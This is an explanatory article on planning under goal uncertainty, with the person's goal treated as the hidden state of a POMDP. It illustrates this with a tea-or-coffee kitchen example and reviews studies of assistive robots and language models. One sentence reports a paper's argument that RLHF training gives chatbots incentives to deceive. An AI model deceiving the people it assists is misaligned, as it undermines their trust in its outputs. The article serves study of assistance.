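# Planning with a person's goal as hidden state

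## Planning when part of the state is hidden

Assistance under goal uncertainty is the problem of choosing helpful actions for a person without knowing for certain what they want. It arises for household robots, self-driving cars and software assistants because people seldom state their goals in full and often start acting on them before saying anything. One established approach uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model from operations research, and treats the person's goal as the hidden part of the state. The machine uses the person's words and movements as evidence about the goal and chooses its actions according to how likely each goal is.

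A small kitchen example shows all the parts. A person comes in wanting either tea or coffee. The assistant, a machine that plans on the person's behalf, cannot observe which and initially assigns tea a probability of 0.6. It can fetch one of the two drinks, which ends the episode. Before that, it can ask one question, and it receives the person's answer correctly nine times in ten. It can also wait and watch the person take a step. Someone who wants tea steps toward the left cupboard with probability 0.8. Someone who wants coffee does so with probability 0.3, perhaps to get a cup.

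| Action | Reward | What follows | What the assistant observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch tea | 10 if the person wants tea, −10 if coffee | The episode ends | Nothing further |
| Fetch coffee | 10 if the person wants coffee, −10 if tea | The episode ends | Nothing further |
| Ask (once only) | −1 | The question is used up | An answer, correct with probability 0.9 |
| Wait | −0.5 | Nothing changes | A step: toward the left cupboard with probability 0.8 (tea) or 0.3 (coffee) |

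The rewards measure what each action is worth to the person, so asking carries a penalty for the interruption and waiting carries a penalty for the delay.

### The kitchen with the goal in view

Suppose the person wears a badge reading "tea" or "coffee". The assistant then faces a Markov decision process (MDP), a planning problem with a visible state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R.

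A *state* contains everything about the situation that affects what happens next or what it is worth. In the kitchen example, the state includes the drink the person wants, whether the assistant has already used its question, and whether the episode is over. It doesn't include the colour of the tiles. It also doesn't include the person's position, because the direction of a step in this example depends only on the wanted drink.

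The *actions* are the four in the table. The *transition function* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Every transition here is certain. Fetching ends the episode, asking uses up the question, waiting changes nothing, and no action alters what the person wants. A more realistic model might give the robot a small chance of dropping the cup. The *reward function* R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The example is difficult because fetching tea is worth 10 in one state and −10 in another.

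MDPs assume the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, the next state and expected reward do not depend on anything earlier. Whether the property holds depends partly on how the modeller defines the state. If the kitchen's state did not include whether the assistant had used its question, the property would fail, because the effect of trying to ask would depend on an earlier event missing from the state.

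A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Kaelbling and colleagues prefer this to the older notion of a plan as a fixed sequence of steps, because a fixed sequence rarely runs as intended in an uncertain world, while a policy covers any state that arises. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. For long or endless tasks, planners usually multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. This has the same effect as assuming that the task will end with probability 1 − γ at each step. The kitchen task is short enough not to need discounting. When the assistant can see the badge, the best policy is to fetch whatever the badge shows, because asking or waiting would lower the reward and provide no new information.

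### The kitchen with the goal hidden

When part of the state is hidden, a Markov decision process (MDP) becomes a partially observable one (POMDP). *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) compares an MDP to a frog jumping between lily pads. In a POMDP, the pond is covered in fog, so the frog no longer knows which pad it is on, but it can gather information before it jumps.

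A POMDP keeps S, A, T and R and adds a set of possible *observations* and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) also includes the planner's starting probabilities in the definition. In the kitchen, the observations are the two possible answers and the direction of a step, the observation function contains the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the starting probability of tea is 0.6. What the assistant can observe depends on what it does, since it gets an answer only after asking a question.

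On a physical robot, sensor data goes through a good deal of processing before it reaches the planner as an observation. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025) describes a system in which perception software turns hand positions, gestures and body pose into labels or feature vectors for the POMDP planner. The observation function should account for that software's errors as well as the unpredictability of the person's behavior.

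A policy for the badge-less kitchen cannot take the state as its input, because the assistant does not know the full state. If the assistant used only the latest observation, it would treat a person who asked for coffee and then stepped left the same as a person who said nothing and stepped left. The most probable state is a better input, and sometimes good enough, but it leaves out the degree of confidence. The assistant would act the same whether the probability of tea was 0.6 or 0.99, although it might be sensible to ask in the first case and go straight to the cupboard in the second. The full record of past actions and observations leaves nothing out, but it gets longer with every step.

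POMDP planners use a *belief* instead, a probability distribution over the states given everything observed so far. In the kitchen it comes down to one number, the probability of tea, because the assistant can keep track of the rest of the state for certain. After taking action a and observing o, the planner replaces the old belief b with a new one, b′, by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

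The sum uses the old belief to predict how probable each state is after the action. The factor in front weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

The belief loses nothing the planner needs because the process has the Markov property. Each later state depends only on the state before it and the action, and each observation depends only on the action and the state it led to. A planner with the right probabilities for the present state therefore has the right probabilities for everything that could follow from any course of action. Two assistants that reach the same probability of tea, one by watching steps and the other from other evidence, should act alike, as long as both have asked their question or neither has. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Unlike the history,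 it stays the same size however long the task goes on, as Lauri and colleagues point out.

As Kaelbling and colleagues note, the belief gives the true probabilities of the states only if the transition and observation models are correct. People who have set off to the left, for example, tend to keep going left. If that is true in this kitchen, a second step left is much weaker evidence of the person's goal than the first, and a planner that treats the two steps as independent evidence will become far too confident. Adding the person's heading to the state fixes this.

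A POMDP can be rewritten as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The planner always knows its own belief, so this MDP has no hidden state, and a policy gives an action for every belief. A policy for a small MDP fits in a table with one row per state, but a table with one row per belief would be infinite, because beliefs form a continuum even when there are only two drinks.

### Actions that change only the belief

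In the kitchen, asking doesn't bring a drink any nearer or influence what the person wants. With the badge in view, asking would be a waste, but when the goal is hidden it can be worthwhile because the answer may change what the assistant fetches. An action taken at least partly to learn the hidden state is an *information-gathering action*, and the information is valuable only if it can improve later choices. If the assistant would fetch tea whatever the person replied, the question would be worth nothing. If the reply could change the choice, the question is worth asking only when the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking. Whether that holds at a probability of 0.6 can be calculated once the rules for choosing actions are in place.

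The best-known example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues used to show what POMDP policies look like. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1. Listening identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is and has many such choices ahead, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. Lowering the reliability of listening to 65% raises the required margin from two to five. The agent's belief summarizes everything relevant in its history, so hearing "left, right, left, left" leaves it with the same belief as hearing "left, left".

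Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP makes no distinction between acting on the world and finding out about it, for example by listening or asking, since nearly every action does some of both. A robot that stops to ask the way also arrives later, and one that drives on may learn that the corridor is a dead end by crashing. The planner compares all its actions by the expected total reward that follows from each.

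This matters a good deal for machines that work around people. *How to be Helpful?* (2017), a paper on robots that support human workers, describes the value POMDPs give to purely informational actions as particularly attractive for collaboration. But many useful actions both gather information and advance the task. Lauri and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that slows down at a junction without signals to find out what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and gets across sooner as a result. According to the review *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a humanoid robot in a handover with a person can probe the person's intent without speaking or stopping the task, by turning the object slightly and seeing how the person responds.

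The kitchen example allows only one question, and a similar limit appears in *MIGU* (2026), a system for robots that follow spoken or gestured instructions. When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot has nearly the same choice as in the kitchen. It can act immediately on the most likely interpretation, or it can ask one yes-or-no question about a feature such as colour or position and then act on the reply without asking anything more.

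### The person's goal as the hidden part

Monahan credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and says that several control theorists arrived at similar formulations at about the same time, including Åström in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Kaelbling and colleagues brought the framework into artificial intelligence three decades later, using a robot lost in an office building as their opening example.

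In that example, as in most early applications, the hidden state was a physical fact, such as where the robot was or whether a machine had a worn part. What a person wants can also be the hidden state. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which the assistant sees the world and the person's actions perfectly and only the goal is hidden, for instance which dish the person means to cook. The paper models this as a collection of MDPs that share the same states, one for each possible goal. The assistant starts each episode in one of them without knowing which. The kitchen example consists of two such MDPs, one that rewards fetching tea and one that rewards fetching coffee. The person behaves differently in each, so watching the person helps the assistant work out which one it is in. The general methods then apply unchanged. The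 belief is a distribution over goals, the person's step toward a cupboard is an observation, and asking a question is an action like any other.

Researchers have since applied the idea beyond the kitchen. In *NOPA* (2023), a planner for home assistants, the state includes a visible household and a hidden goal. The helper is rewarded when the household satisfies that goal, minus a penalty for its own actions. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework to test language models. The hidden state is the task a user has in mind. The user opens with a vague request, and the model can keep talking or commit to a task. After each turn, the researchers had the model rank 15 candidate tasks, including the correct one.

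When the opening request was vaguest, the 14 models on average ranked the right task first when they committed in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of professional work tasks and 32% of coding tasks. People in the same setting did so in 48%. The shopping result cannot be explained by an inability to carry out the task, because the same models scored between 81% and 88% when given a full specification. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran with reasoning off or at the lowest available setting, so the figures may understate what they or their successors can do. Although the test is described as a POMDP, the models were ordinary language models with no POMDP planner attached.

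The models erred in different ways. GPT-5.4 committed after about two turns or fewer on average and learned almost nothing from the conversation. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, continued for six to eight turns but found the right task in only 16% to 25% of cases. Asking more questions helps little unless the answers move the model's belief toward the right goal.

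## Pipelines that fix the goal first, and when they are enough

A planner can settle on one goal at the outset and plan as if that goal were certain, instead of keeping a belief over goals. In the kitchen, the assistant would guess what the badge shows and then act as though it had read it. Such a system is called a *pipeline* because each stage passes one finished result to the next. Research on assistance has long used this order. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes the classical approach as inferring a person's intention and then selecting actions that help the person reach it. Engineers can build and test each stage separately, and on many tasks a pipeline does almost as well as a planner that keeps a belief over goals.

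### From an instruction to a movement

*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman tidying a room. She has put several books into a box and now asks a robot to pass her "that from the sofa".

A pipeline starts by parsing the sentence, which separates the requested action (pass) from the object (that) and the place (from the sofa). The next step, *grounding*, maps words or gestures to objects, actions or conditions that a planner can use. If the room has one sofa, "the sofa" is easy to ground. "That" could be a book, a coat or a cushion, so the grounding stage scores each candidate and writes the highest-scoring one into a goal condition, a statement that is either true or false in any state of the room. Here it might be "the person is holding book 0".

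A planner then looks for a sequence of actions that makes the condition true, given what each action requires and changes. To pick up book 0, for instance, the robot must be at the sofa. The resulting plan is to go to the sofa, pick up the book, go to the person and hand it over. A controller turns each step into motor commands and checks that the step worked, for example that the gripper has closed on something.

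In the early 2020s, researchers began using language models for much of the grounding. SayCan, a robot planner from 2022, used one to score how likely each of the robot's subtasks was to help with an instruction. As Wan and colleagues point out, the instructions it was given required little guessing. In the most ambiguous one, someone had spilled a coke and wanted something to clean it up with, and the only cleaning tool there was a sponge. MIGU, the 2026 system described earlier, grounds gestures as well as speech.

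### Where the uncertainty disappears

Suppose the grounding stage gives the book a probability of 0.5, the coat 0.3 and the cushion 0.2. The goal condition includes only the book, so the planner returns the same plan as it would if the book had scored 0.99. Nothing in the goal condition favors bringing the book and the coat in one trip, or holding up the book and waiting for a nod. The controller can detect that the gripper missed the book, but not that the person wanted the coat, because handing over the book counts as success.

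A designer can keep the probabilities instead. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) does this for machines that a person and a computer steer together. Its policy sets how strongly the computer assists, using the current probability of each goal as one of its inputs.

Wan and colleagues' own system, FISER, does discard them. FISER is a small neural network in two parts. The first reads a description of the room, the person's earlier actions and the instruction, and predicts the task, such as which object to hand over. The second receives the predicted task in place of the instruction and chooses the robot's actions. In the best-performing version, the researchers trained the second part only on correct tasks and then tested it on the first part's predictions, so it had no chance to learn how to handle a doubtful prediction.

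They tested it on HandMeThat, a text-based household benchmark in which a person works for a while, stops, and gives the robot one instruction. The instructions have four levels of difficulty, and those at level 1 are unambiguous. At level 2, the person's earlier actions resolve the ambiguity. Level 3 also requires reasoning about the wording. If there are books all over the room, and one of them is on the sofa with the only coat, "that from the sofa" probably means the book, because someone who wanted the coat would have asked for the coat. At level 4, the available information isn't enough to determine what the person wants. For example, any fruit would complete the picnic, but the person may feel like an apple.

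| Success rate (%) | People | Small network, words straight to actions | Small network, task first (FISER) | GPT-4 Turbo, words straight to actions | GPT-4 Turbo, task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 100 | 77.7 | 89.0 | 82 | 80 |
| Level 2 | 80 | 55.3 | 74.0 | 25 | 36 |
| Level 3 | 40 | 36.3 | 52.3 | 13 | 18 |
| Level 4 | 30 | 38.3 | 42.7 | 9 | 17 |

Predicting the task first raised the small network's success by 4 to 19 percentage points, depending on the level. It also helped GPT-4 Turbo on every level except the first. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so its scores are better evidence of whether the extra step helps than of what current language models can do. The small network also beat people on the two hardest levels, probably because it was trained on the benchmark's own episodes. It could learn from them which objects the simulated people tend to want, which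 matters most when the instruction doesn't make that clear.

Wan and colleagues compared a system that names one task with systems that name none, but they did not include one that keeps several tasks open, which is the most important alternative here. Their result supports making the goal explicit, which a POMDP also does, but it does not support discarding the other candidate tasks. The first part of FISER picked the right object in 93.4% of cases at level 1 but only 68.1% at level 4, and the second part received a single object at both levels.

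Each added stage is another point where the pipeline commits to a prediction. When the network predicted the person's own subgoal before predicting the robot's task, success rose from 42.7% to 51.0% at level 4 but fell from 89.0% to 72.0% at level 1. The researchers suggest that the easy instructions did not require knowing the person's wider plan, and that predicting it anyway used up capacity the network needed for choosing actions.

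### Thresholds and calibrated requests for help

The simplest repair is a confidence threshold. The pipeline acts if the most likely goal's probability exceeds, say, 0.9, and asks the person otherwise. This is similar to POMDP planning, where the best policy in the tiger problem also uses a threshold, but that threshold depends on the rewards and the reliability of listening. A fixed threshold of 0.9 requires the same confidence for choosing a medicine as for choosing a drink, even though the wrong medicine could do more harm.

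A fixed threshold also relies on accurate probabilities, but language models and other neural networks can give 0.9 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, deals with this by setting the cut-off from past cases. Suppose engineers have 99 past instructions with known goals and want to exclude the right goal on no more than 10% of new ones. For each past instruction, they record the probability that the grounding stage gave to the right goal. They then sort the 99 values from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cut-off. For a new instruction, the assistant keeps every goal whose probability is at least the cut-off. If exactly one goal remains, the assistant acts on it. Otherwise, it asks.

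With a cut-off of 0.3, an assistant that assigns a probability of 0.6 to tea and 0.4 to coffee keeps both and asks which one the person wants. If it assigns 0.75 to tea and 0.25 to coffee, it keeps only tea and fetches it. The remaining goals include the right one at least 90% of the time, even if the assistant's probabilities are poor, as long as new instructions come from the same mix as the earlier ones. Poor probabilities leave more goals to choose from and lead to more questions.

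The guarantee is an average over instructions, so the assistant could do much worse than 90% on one unusual kind of request and make up for it on the rest. It also covers only how often the assistant is wrong, not how much harm a mistake does. And the assistant can still only ask or commit when it receives the instruction. It never considers starting on something useful and asking later.

### Asking after a failure and asking as part of the plan

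Another common repair is to ask for help when something goes wrong. A robot that cannot reach a part can ask a person to pass it. Gopalan and Tellex contrasted this with asking questions to find out the true state of the world in *Modeling and Solving Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks Using POMDPs* (2015). They observed that earlier robots, including one Tellex and others described the year before, asked a question only after a failure. Systems for following spoken commands, some of them also Tellex's work, did not include questions in their plans at all.

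Failure questions work well for obstacles the robot can detect, but a wrong goal often produces no failure it can detect. If the person wants coffee and the robot fetches tea, every step of the plan succeeds, and the robot gets its first sign of the mistake from the person's reaction. By then, the mistake may or may not be easy to fix.

Gopalan and Tellex built a planner for a robot that helps a person change a baby's diaper. The hidden state includes the person's goal, their current action, and whether the baby has a rash that needs ointment, which happens half the time. In the first version, the person says what they are doing after each action, and the robot misinterprets this 20% of the time. The team ran this version on a real Baxter robot, which handed over the diaper or the ointment as needed.

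In the second version, which the paper reports only in simulation, the person does not narrate, so the robot has to ask whether the ointment is needed. Asking is one of the planner's actions, alongside fetching things, and a pipeline lacks this structure. But the experiment is weak evidence that the planner asks at the right times, because the reward function deducts 10 points if the robot fetches or skips the ointment without asking first, which nearly makes the question compulsory. A fairer test would penalize only the wrong outcome and leave the planner to compute whether asking was worthwhile. The experiments also compared different ways of solving the POMDP and did not include a pipeline.

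### Questions about goals the person left out

A pipeline can also ask questions before anything has gone wrong, which matters most when an instruction is clear but incomplete. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. It grounded every word correctly and achieved the stated goal. A confidence threshold on that goal would not have helped, because the goal was never in doubt.

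Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can recover such missing goals. They generated 500 problems from five standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and operating planetary rovers, with two to six goal conditions per problem. They removed some of these conditions from the robot's list. They also added false facts to the person's picture of the starting situation, so the person's plan made sense to them but would not work in reality. Each model saw the person's plan and both versions of the problem, but only the robot's shortened list of goals, and had to name the full set. In one example, the robot knows that block 5 should be on block 1, but the person also wants it to be holding block 2 and to have put block 3 on block 4. An answer counted as correct only if it included every condition and nothing extra.

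In the first experiment, the prompts asked the models to name the goals directly, as a final answer in a set format. They didn't offer questions as an option, which may explain why none of the models asked one. In the second experiment, the researchers had each model write questions, and another language model that knew the true goals answered them in the person's place. The researchers then added these answers to the original prompt. They tried two wordings of the prompt.

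| Fully correct answers (%), without → with questions | Gemma-4-26B, first wording | Gemma-4-26B, second wording | Qwen3.5-27B, first wording | Qwen3.5-27B, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 → 42 | 11 → 47 | 19 → 27 | 18 → 28 |
| Childsnack | 20 → 18 | 17 → 22 | 24 → 13 | 20 → 11 |
| Driverlog | 31 → 32 | 16 → 30 | 39 → 31 | 33 → 36 |
| Rovers | 22 → 21 | 13 → 25 | 52 → 37 | 43 → 32 |
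| Satellite | 4 → 8 | 1 → 10 | 12 → 11 | 1 → 11 |

Asking questions helped both models a lot on Blocksworld. Elsewhere the results depended on the model and the wording, and Qwen did worse after asking in six of its ten comparisons. One reason is that the replies led the models to add conditions that weren't part of the person's goal. With the first wording, asking questions raised the share of answers with added conditions from 11% to 36% for Qwen and from 17% to 33% for Gemma.

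The stand-in for the person was also unreliable. It sometimes listed every goal, which left the model nothing to infer, and sometimes made false statements, such as that the robot's list was already complete. A planner with an observation function would discount replies according to how often they are wrong, as the kitchen assistant does with its 0.9. These models had no such figure and had to judge the replies themselves. The exact numbers may not carry over, because real people would make different mistakes and larger models might handle bad answers better, but adding a question stage to a pipeline does not guarantee a better goal.

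### Learning a reward, then optimizing it

In Sikes and Sreedharan's second experiment, all the questions come before the model fixes the goal. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) compares a similar approach, *reward learning*, with *assistance*. In reward learning, one module infers what the person wants and a second acts on the result, whereas in assistance a single policy does both and treats the person's reward function as a hidden part of the environment. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, explained its argument on the podcast TalkRL. He credits the idea of treating the reward function as hidden to earlier work, including that of Fern and colleagues.

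Reward learning in this sense does not have to commit to one goal. As Shah describes it, the first module can pass on a distribution over reward functions, and the second module then maximizes the expected reward under it. Such a system can hedge, for instance by bringing both the book and the coat. But the second module cannot ask questions, so it cannot make a plan that depends on what it will find out later.

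Shah illustrates this with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and finish the pie. A system with two separate modules cannot represent this plan, because the plan has physical actions both before and after the question. If the system waits for the first module to finish, nothing happens until Alice gets back. If it guesses, it makes the crust but then carries on with a filling she may not want.

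The two approaches are equivalent when the assistant does all its communicating before it acts. Fixing the goal first is therefore not a disadvantage in itself if the assistant can ask every worthwhile question at the start.

Shah also argues that an assistive robot can limit its questions to those that matter for its plans. A reward-learning system can choose its questions carefully too, but if the learning module has no information about what the acting module will do, it can't identify which answers would make a difference. It might ask whether Alice prefers vanilla or chocolate ice cream when the robot is only baking a pie.

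This distinction is about how a system behaves in use, which Shah separates from how developers train it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, usually fits a reward model to people's judgments of the chatbot's outputs and then trains the chatbot to score well on it. Shah points out that this training can produce a system that behaves in either way, even though the training itself looks like reward learning. For example, a chatbot may learn to ask questions midway through a task if the judges prefer it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that the training should change too, because RLHF creates incentives for deception. They propose training assistants in games where the person and the assistant share a goal that the assistant cannot see.

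### When a pipeline is enough

Planning while still learning the goal is harder to engineer than fixing the goal first. *AssistanceZero* notes that earlier work on such shared-goal games used about ten or fewer possible reward settings, in small grid worlds. The paper works with about 10⁴⁰⁰, so the size of the goal space is now less of a barrier, but a builder still needs a reason to take on the extra work.

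A pipeline loses little when the instruction settles the goal, mistakes are easy to undo, no action serves several goals at once, and asking questions takes little effort. A task doesn't have to meet all four conditions, because some can make up for others. If the instruction settles the goal, fixing the goal first discards no uncertainty, and the other three conditions hardly matter. If it doesn't, but the person is available and gives reliable answers, the pipeline can ask first and plan afterwards. If mistakes are easy to undo, the assistant can act on its best guess and correct it later, as long as the person notices mistakes and says so. Actions that serve several goals matter when the assistant can't yet find out which goal is right. For example, the assistant can make the pie crust while it waits, but only if its planner represents more than one possible pie.

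Fixing the goal first is enough for setting a kitchen timer. "Set a timer for ten minutes" leaves almost no uncertainty about the goal, and if the assistant mishears "ten" as "two", it can read the time back and the person can quickly correct it. A planner that kept a belief over durations would behave in nearly the same way.

Fixing the goal first can work badly when the instruction is ambiguous, a mistake is hard to undo and asking is disruptive. Suppose someone says "clear the table, people are coming at seven" and goes to another room for a video call. The table holds dirty plates, a pile of post and a child's half-finished jigsaw. The instruction doesn't say whether the jigsaw has to go, and nobody could easily put it back together before seven. A pipeline that grounds the instruction as "nothing is on the table" will break up the jigsaw, and one that asks whenever it is unsure will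 interrupt the call before moving a plate. A planner that keeps both readings open can take the plates to the kitchen first, which is right on either reading, and ask about the jigsaw after the call.

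## Writing the person into the environment model

A planner that considers several possible goals has to predict what the person will do under each. It predicts this with a *human model*, an assumption about how likely a person with a given goal is to take each action in a given situation. The kitchen example uses a very small human model, consisting of the probabilities that a tea drinker and a coffee drinker step left. With these probabilities, the planner can treat the person as a part of the environment that responds with known probabilities, like a door that sometimes sticks.

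### The hidden-goal MDP

Fern and colleagues define their model, the *hidden-goal MDP*, with nine elements. Only the person's goal is hidden. The starting situation and the goal are chosen at random. The assistant and the person then take turns, one action at a time, until one of them reaches a goal state or time runs out.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | Visible states | Where the person stands, whether the assistant has used its question, whether the episode is over |
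| G | Possible goals (a finite set) | Tea, coffee |
| A | The assistant's actions, usually including doing nothing | Fetch tea, fetch coffee, ask, wait |
| U | The person's actions | Step left, step right, answer "tea", answer "coffee" |
| T(s, g, x, s′) | Probability that action x, by either of them, leads from s to s′ when the goal is g | A step left usually takes the person to the left cupboard |
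| R(s, g, x) | Reward for action x, by either of them, when the goal is g | 10 for fetching the right drink, −10 for the wrong one |
| π(s, g, u) | The human model: probability that a person with goal g takes action u in state s | 0.8 for a step left if the goal is tea, 0.3 if it is coffee |
| I_S | Starting probabilities of the states | The person starts in the middle of the room |
| I_G | Starting probabilities of the goals | 0.6 for tea, 0.4 for coffee |

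The state now includes the person's position, so that the person's steps change something in the room.

The reward function scores both the person's and the assistant's actions from the person's point of view, so the assistant gets credit for saving the person effort. One of Fern and colleagues' tests of their framework used a file browser in which the goals are destination folders and the assistant offers shortcuts. If each click lowers the total reward, a shortcut that saves clicks raises it, even though the person would have found the folder anyway.

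The human model can describe any behavior, sensible or not, that depends only on the current state and the goal. The basic model therefore can't represent a person who remembers finding a cupboard empty, unless the state records what they found. The person and the assistant take turns, though the model easily extends to several actions in a row. They can't act at the same moment, but Fern and colleagues suggest that many tasks that seem to require this can be split into separate threads, each with its own turn-taking assistant.

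### Folding the person into the transition function

The modeller converts the hidden-goal MDP, which has two actors, into a POMDP, which has one, by combining the assistant's turn and the person's turn into a single transition.

Suppose the visible state is s, the goal is g and the assistant takes action a. The world moves to some intermediate state m with probability T(s, g, a, m). The person sees m and takes action u with probability π(m, g, u). The world then moves to s′ with probability T(m, g, u, s′). Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of one particular path from s to s′, and adding up all the paths gives the new transition function F:

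F((s, g), a, (s′, g)) = Σₘ T(s, g, a, m) × Σᵤ π(m, g, u) T(m, g, u, s′)

The state of the new problem is the pair (s, g). The probability of moving to a pair with a different goal is zero, because the goal stays fixed for the whole episode. The new reward is the reward for the planner's own action plus the average reward for the person's reply.

In the kitchen, suppose the person is standing in the middle and the assistant waits. Waiting changes nothing, so m is the same as s and the first sum disappears. Suppose that one time in ten, a dog underfoot keeps the person from moving. A person who wants tea tries to step left with probability 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9, so they move left with probability 0.72. The other entries follow in the same way.

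| Where the person ends up | If the goal is tea | If the goal is coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Left cupboard | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Right cupboard | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Still in the middle | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this table, people in the room tend to move left or right depending on a variable the planner cannot observe. The table does not represent the person as someone who makes decisions.

The person's action is the observation. If the assistant sees an attempted step to the left, it multiplies the starting probability of tea by 0.8 and that of coffee by 0.3, which gives 0.48 and 0.12. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.8 for tea and 0.2 for coffee. The dog doesn't affect this update, because it gets in the way equally often whatever the person wants. The dog would matter if the assistant could see only where the person ended up. Seeing the person still in the middle would then leave the probability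 of tea at 0.6.

Standard POMDP software requires the observation to depend on the planner's action and the state that follows, but the person's step happens during the transition to that state. The modeller can fix this by storing the latest observation in the state.

Fern and colleagues also let the transition function T depend on the goal, mainly to model communication. A kettle boils at the same rate whatever the person wants, but if the assistant asks a question and the model treats the reply as a change in the state, such as a line of text on a screen, that change depends on the person's goal. The modeller can instead treat the reply as one of the person's actions, with π assigning a probability of 0.9 to the true answer. The assistant's belief about the goal changes in the same way under both versions.

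Although only the goal is hidden, the hardest problems of this kind are as hard to solve as those of POMDPs in general.

### Why the person's policy has to be fixed

Writing the person into the environment model is exact if the person follows a fixed policy, given the goal and what is publicly visible. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the general result that if everyone else in a game follows a fixed policy, the remaining player faces an ordinary MDP, and the best policy for that MDP is the best response to the others. He also points out that making a fixed unknown, such as a goal, part of the state is known in game theory as the Harsanyi transformation, which replaces uncertainty about another player's preferences with a chance move at the start of the game.

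A fixed policy can still respond to the assistant. The visible state may include where the assistant is and what it has just done, so the human model can represent a person who steps aside to let it pass. The person's actions can vary, but the rule that connects situations to actions has to stay the same. If the person also acts on memories, the modeller can add them to the state. Any memories the assistant can't observe become hidden variables, like the goal.

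The assumption fails when the person learns. If they notice that the assistant watches their feet, they may start stepping left on purpose when they want tea and avoid it when they want coffee. Say the probability of a left step rises from 0.8 to 0.95 when they want tea and falls from 0.3 to 0.05 when they want coffee. A left step should now raise the probability of tea from 0.6 to about 0.97, but an assistant with the old human model raises it only to 0.8 and may ask a question it doesn't need to. The person might instead get used to being served and wander about while waiting, stepping left half the time whichever drink they want. A left step then gives no evidence about the drink, so the probability of tea should stay at 0.6, but the assistant still raises it to 0.8.

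If the assistant also learns, it and the person are each adapting to a partner who is changing. The data the assistant collected last month describe how the person responded to the assistant as it was then. Garrido-Merchán points out that the usual convergence guarantees for reinforcement learning no longer apply, because the solution each learner is approaching changes as the others learn. Two learners may even keep cycling without settling. He therefore considers treating others as part of the environment to be exact when they are fixed, but only an analogy when everyone is learning.

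How much this matters for an assistant depends mostly on the time scale. People hardly change their habits while waiting for one cup of tea, so a fixed human model can be good enough for one episode but out of date after six months of use. One remedy is to re-estimate the model from time to time. Another, which Garrido-Merchán lists among the standard responses, is to treat whatever changes in the person as part of the state. The person's behavior then varies according to a fixed rule, so the person can again be folded into the environment model.

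### When the person counts on the assistant

Sometimes the human model is hard to write down even when nobody is learning. If two people have to lift a table together, neither will start unless they expect the other to help. A human model for such a task has to include what the person expects the robot to do, but the planner is still trying to compute the robot's policy. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

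A modeller can assume that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. That is reasonable for someone fetching their own drink, but it fails when the task needs both the person and the robot. At the other extreme, the modeller can assume that the two follow a jointly computed plan, but then people have to learn and follow a policy that may be too complicated to explain. You et al. take a middle course. They first pretend that the person also controls the robot and sees everything it sees, and they compute the value of every pair of human and robot actions. They then give better pairs a higher probability, with a setting called the temperature that controls how erratic the person is. Finally, they get the probability of each human action by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that include it.

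The method was tested on a simulated repair job in a grid of twelve cells. Two devices are broken. To repair one, the person has to bring a component from a toolbox, and then the person and the robot have to work on the device at the same time. A third device needs maintenance, which the robot can do alone. The person prefers to start with either the left or the right broken device, and the robot initially gives each preference a probability of 0.5.

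The team represented the person as a *finite-state controller*, a set of linked nodes. Each node gives probabilities for the person's next action, and the link followed to the next node depends on what the person has just done and seen. Every node belongs to one of the two preferences, so the current node, a single hidden variable, captures both what the person wants and how far they have got. With at most 50 nodes, the controller for the left-first person covered only 13 steps of a job that takes 15. With 100 nodes, the two controllers covered 22 and 18 steps, and the robot's policy got all three devices working.

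The method models people as expecting the robot to cooperate sensibly. A real person who has never worked with the robot, or who saw it drop a component yesterday, may expect much less and go off to do something else.

### What else to hide

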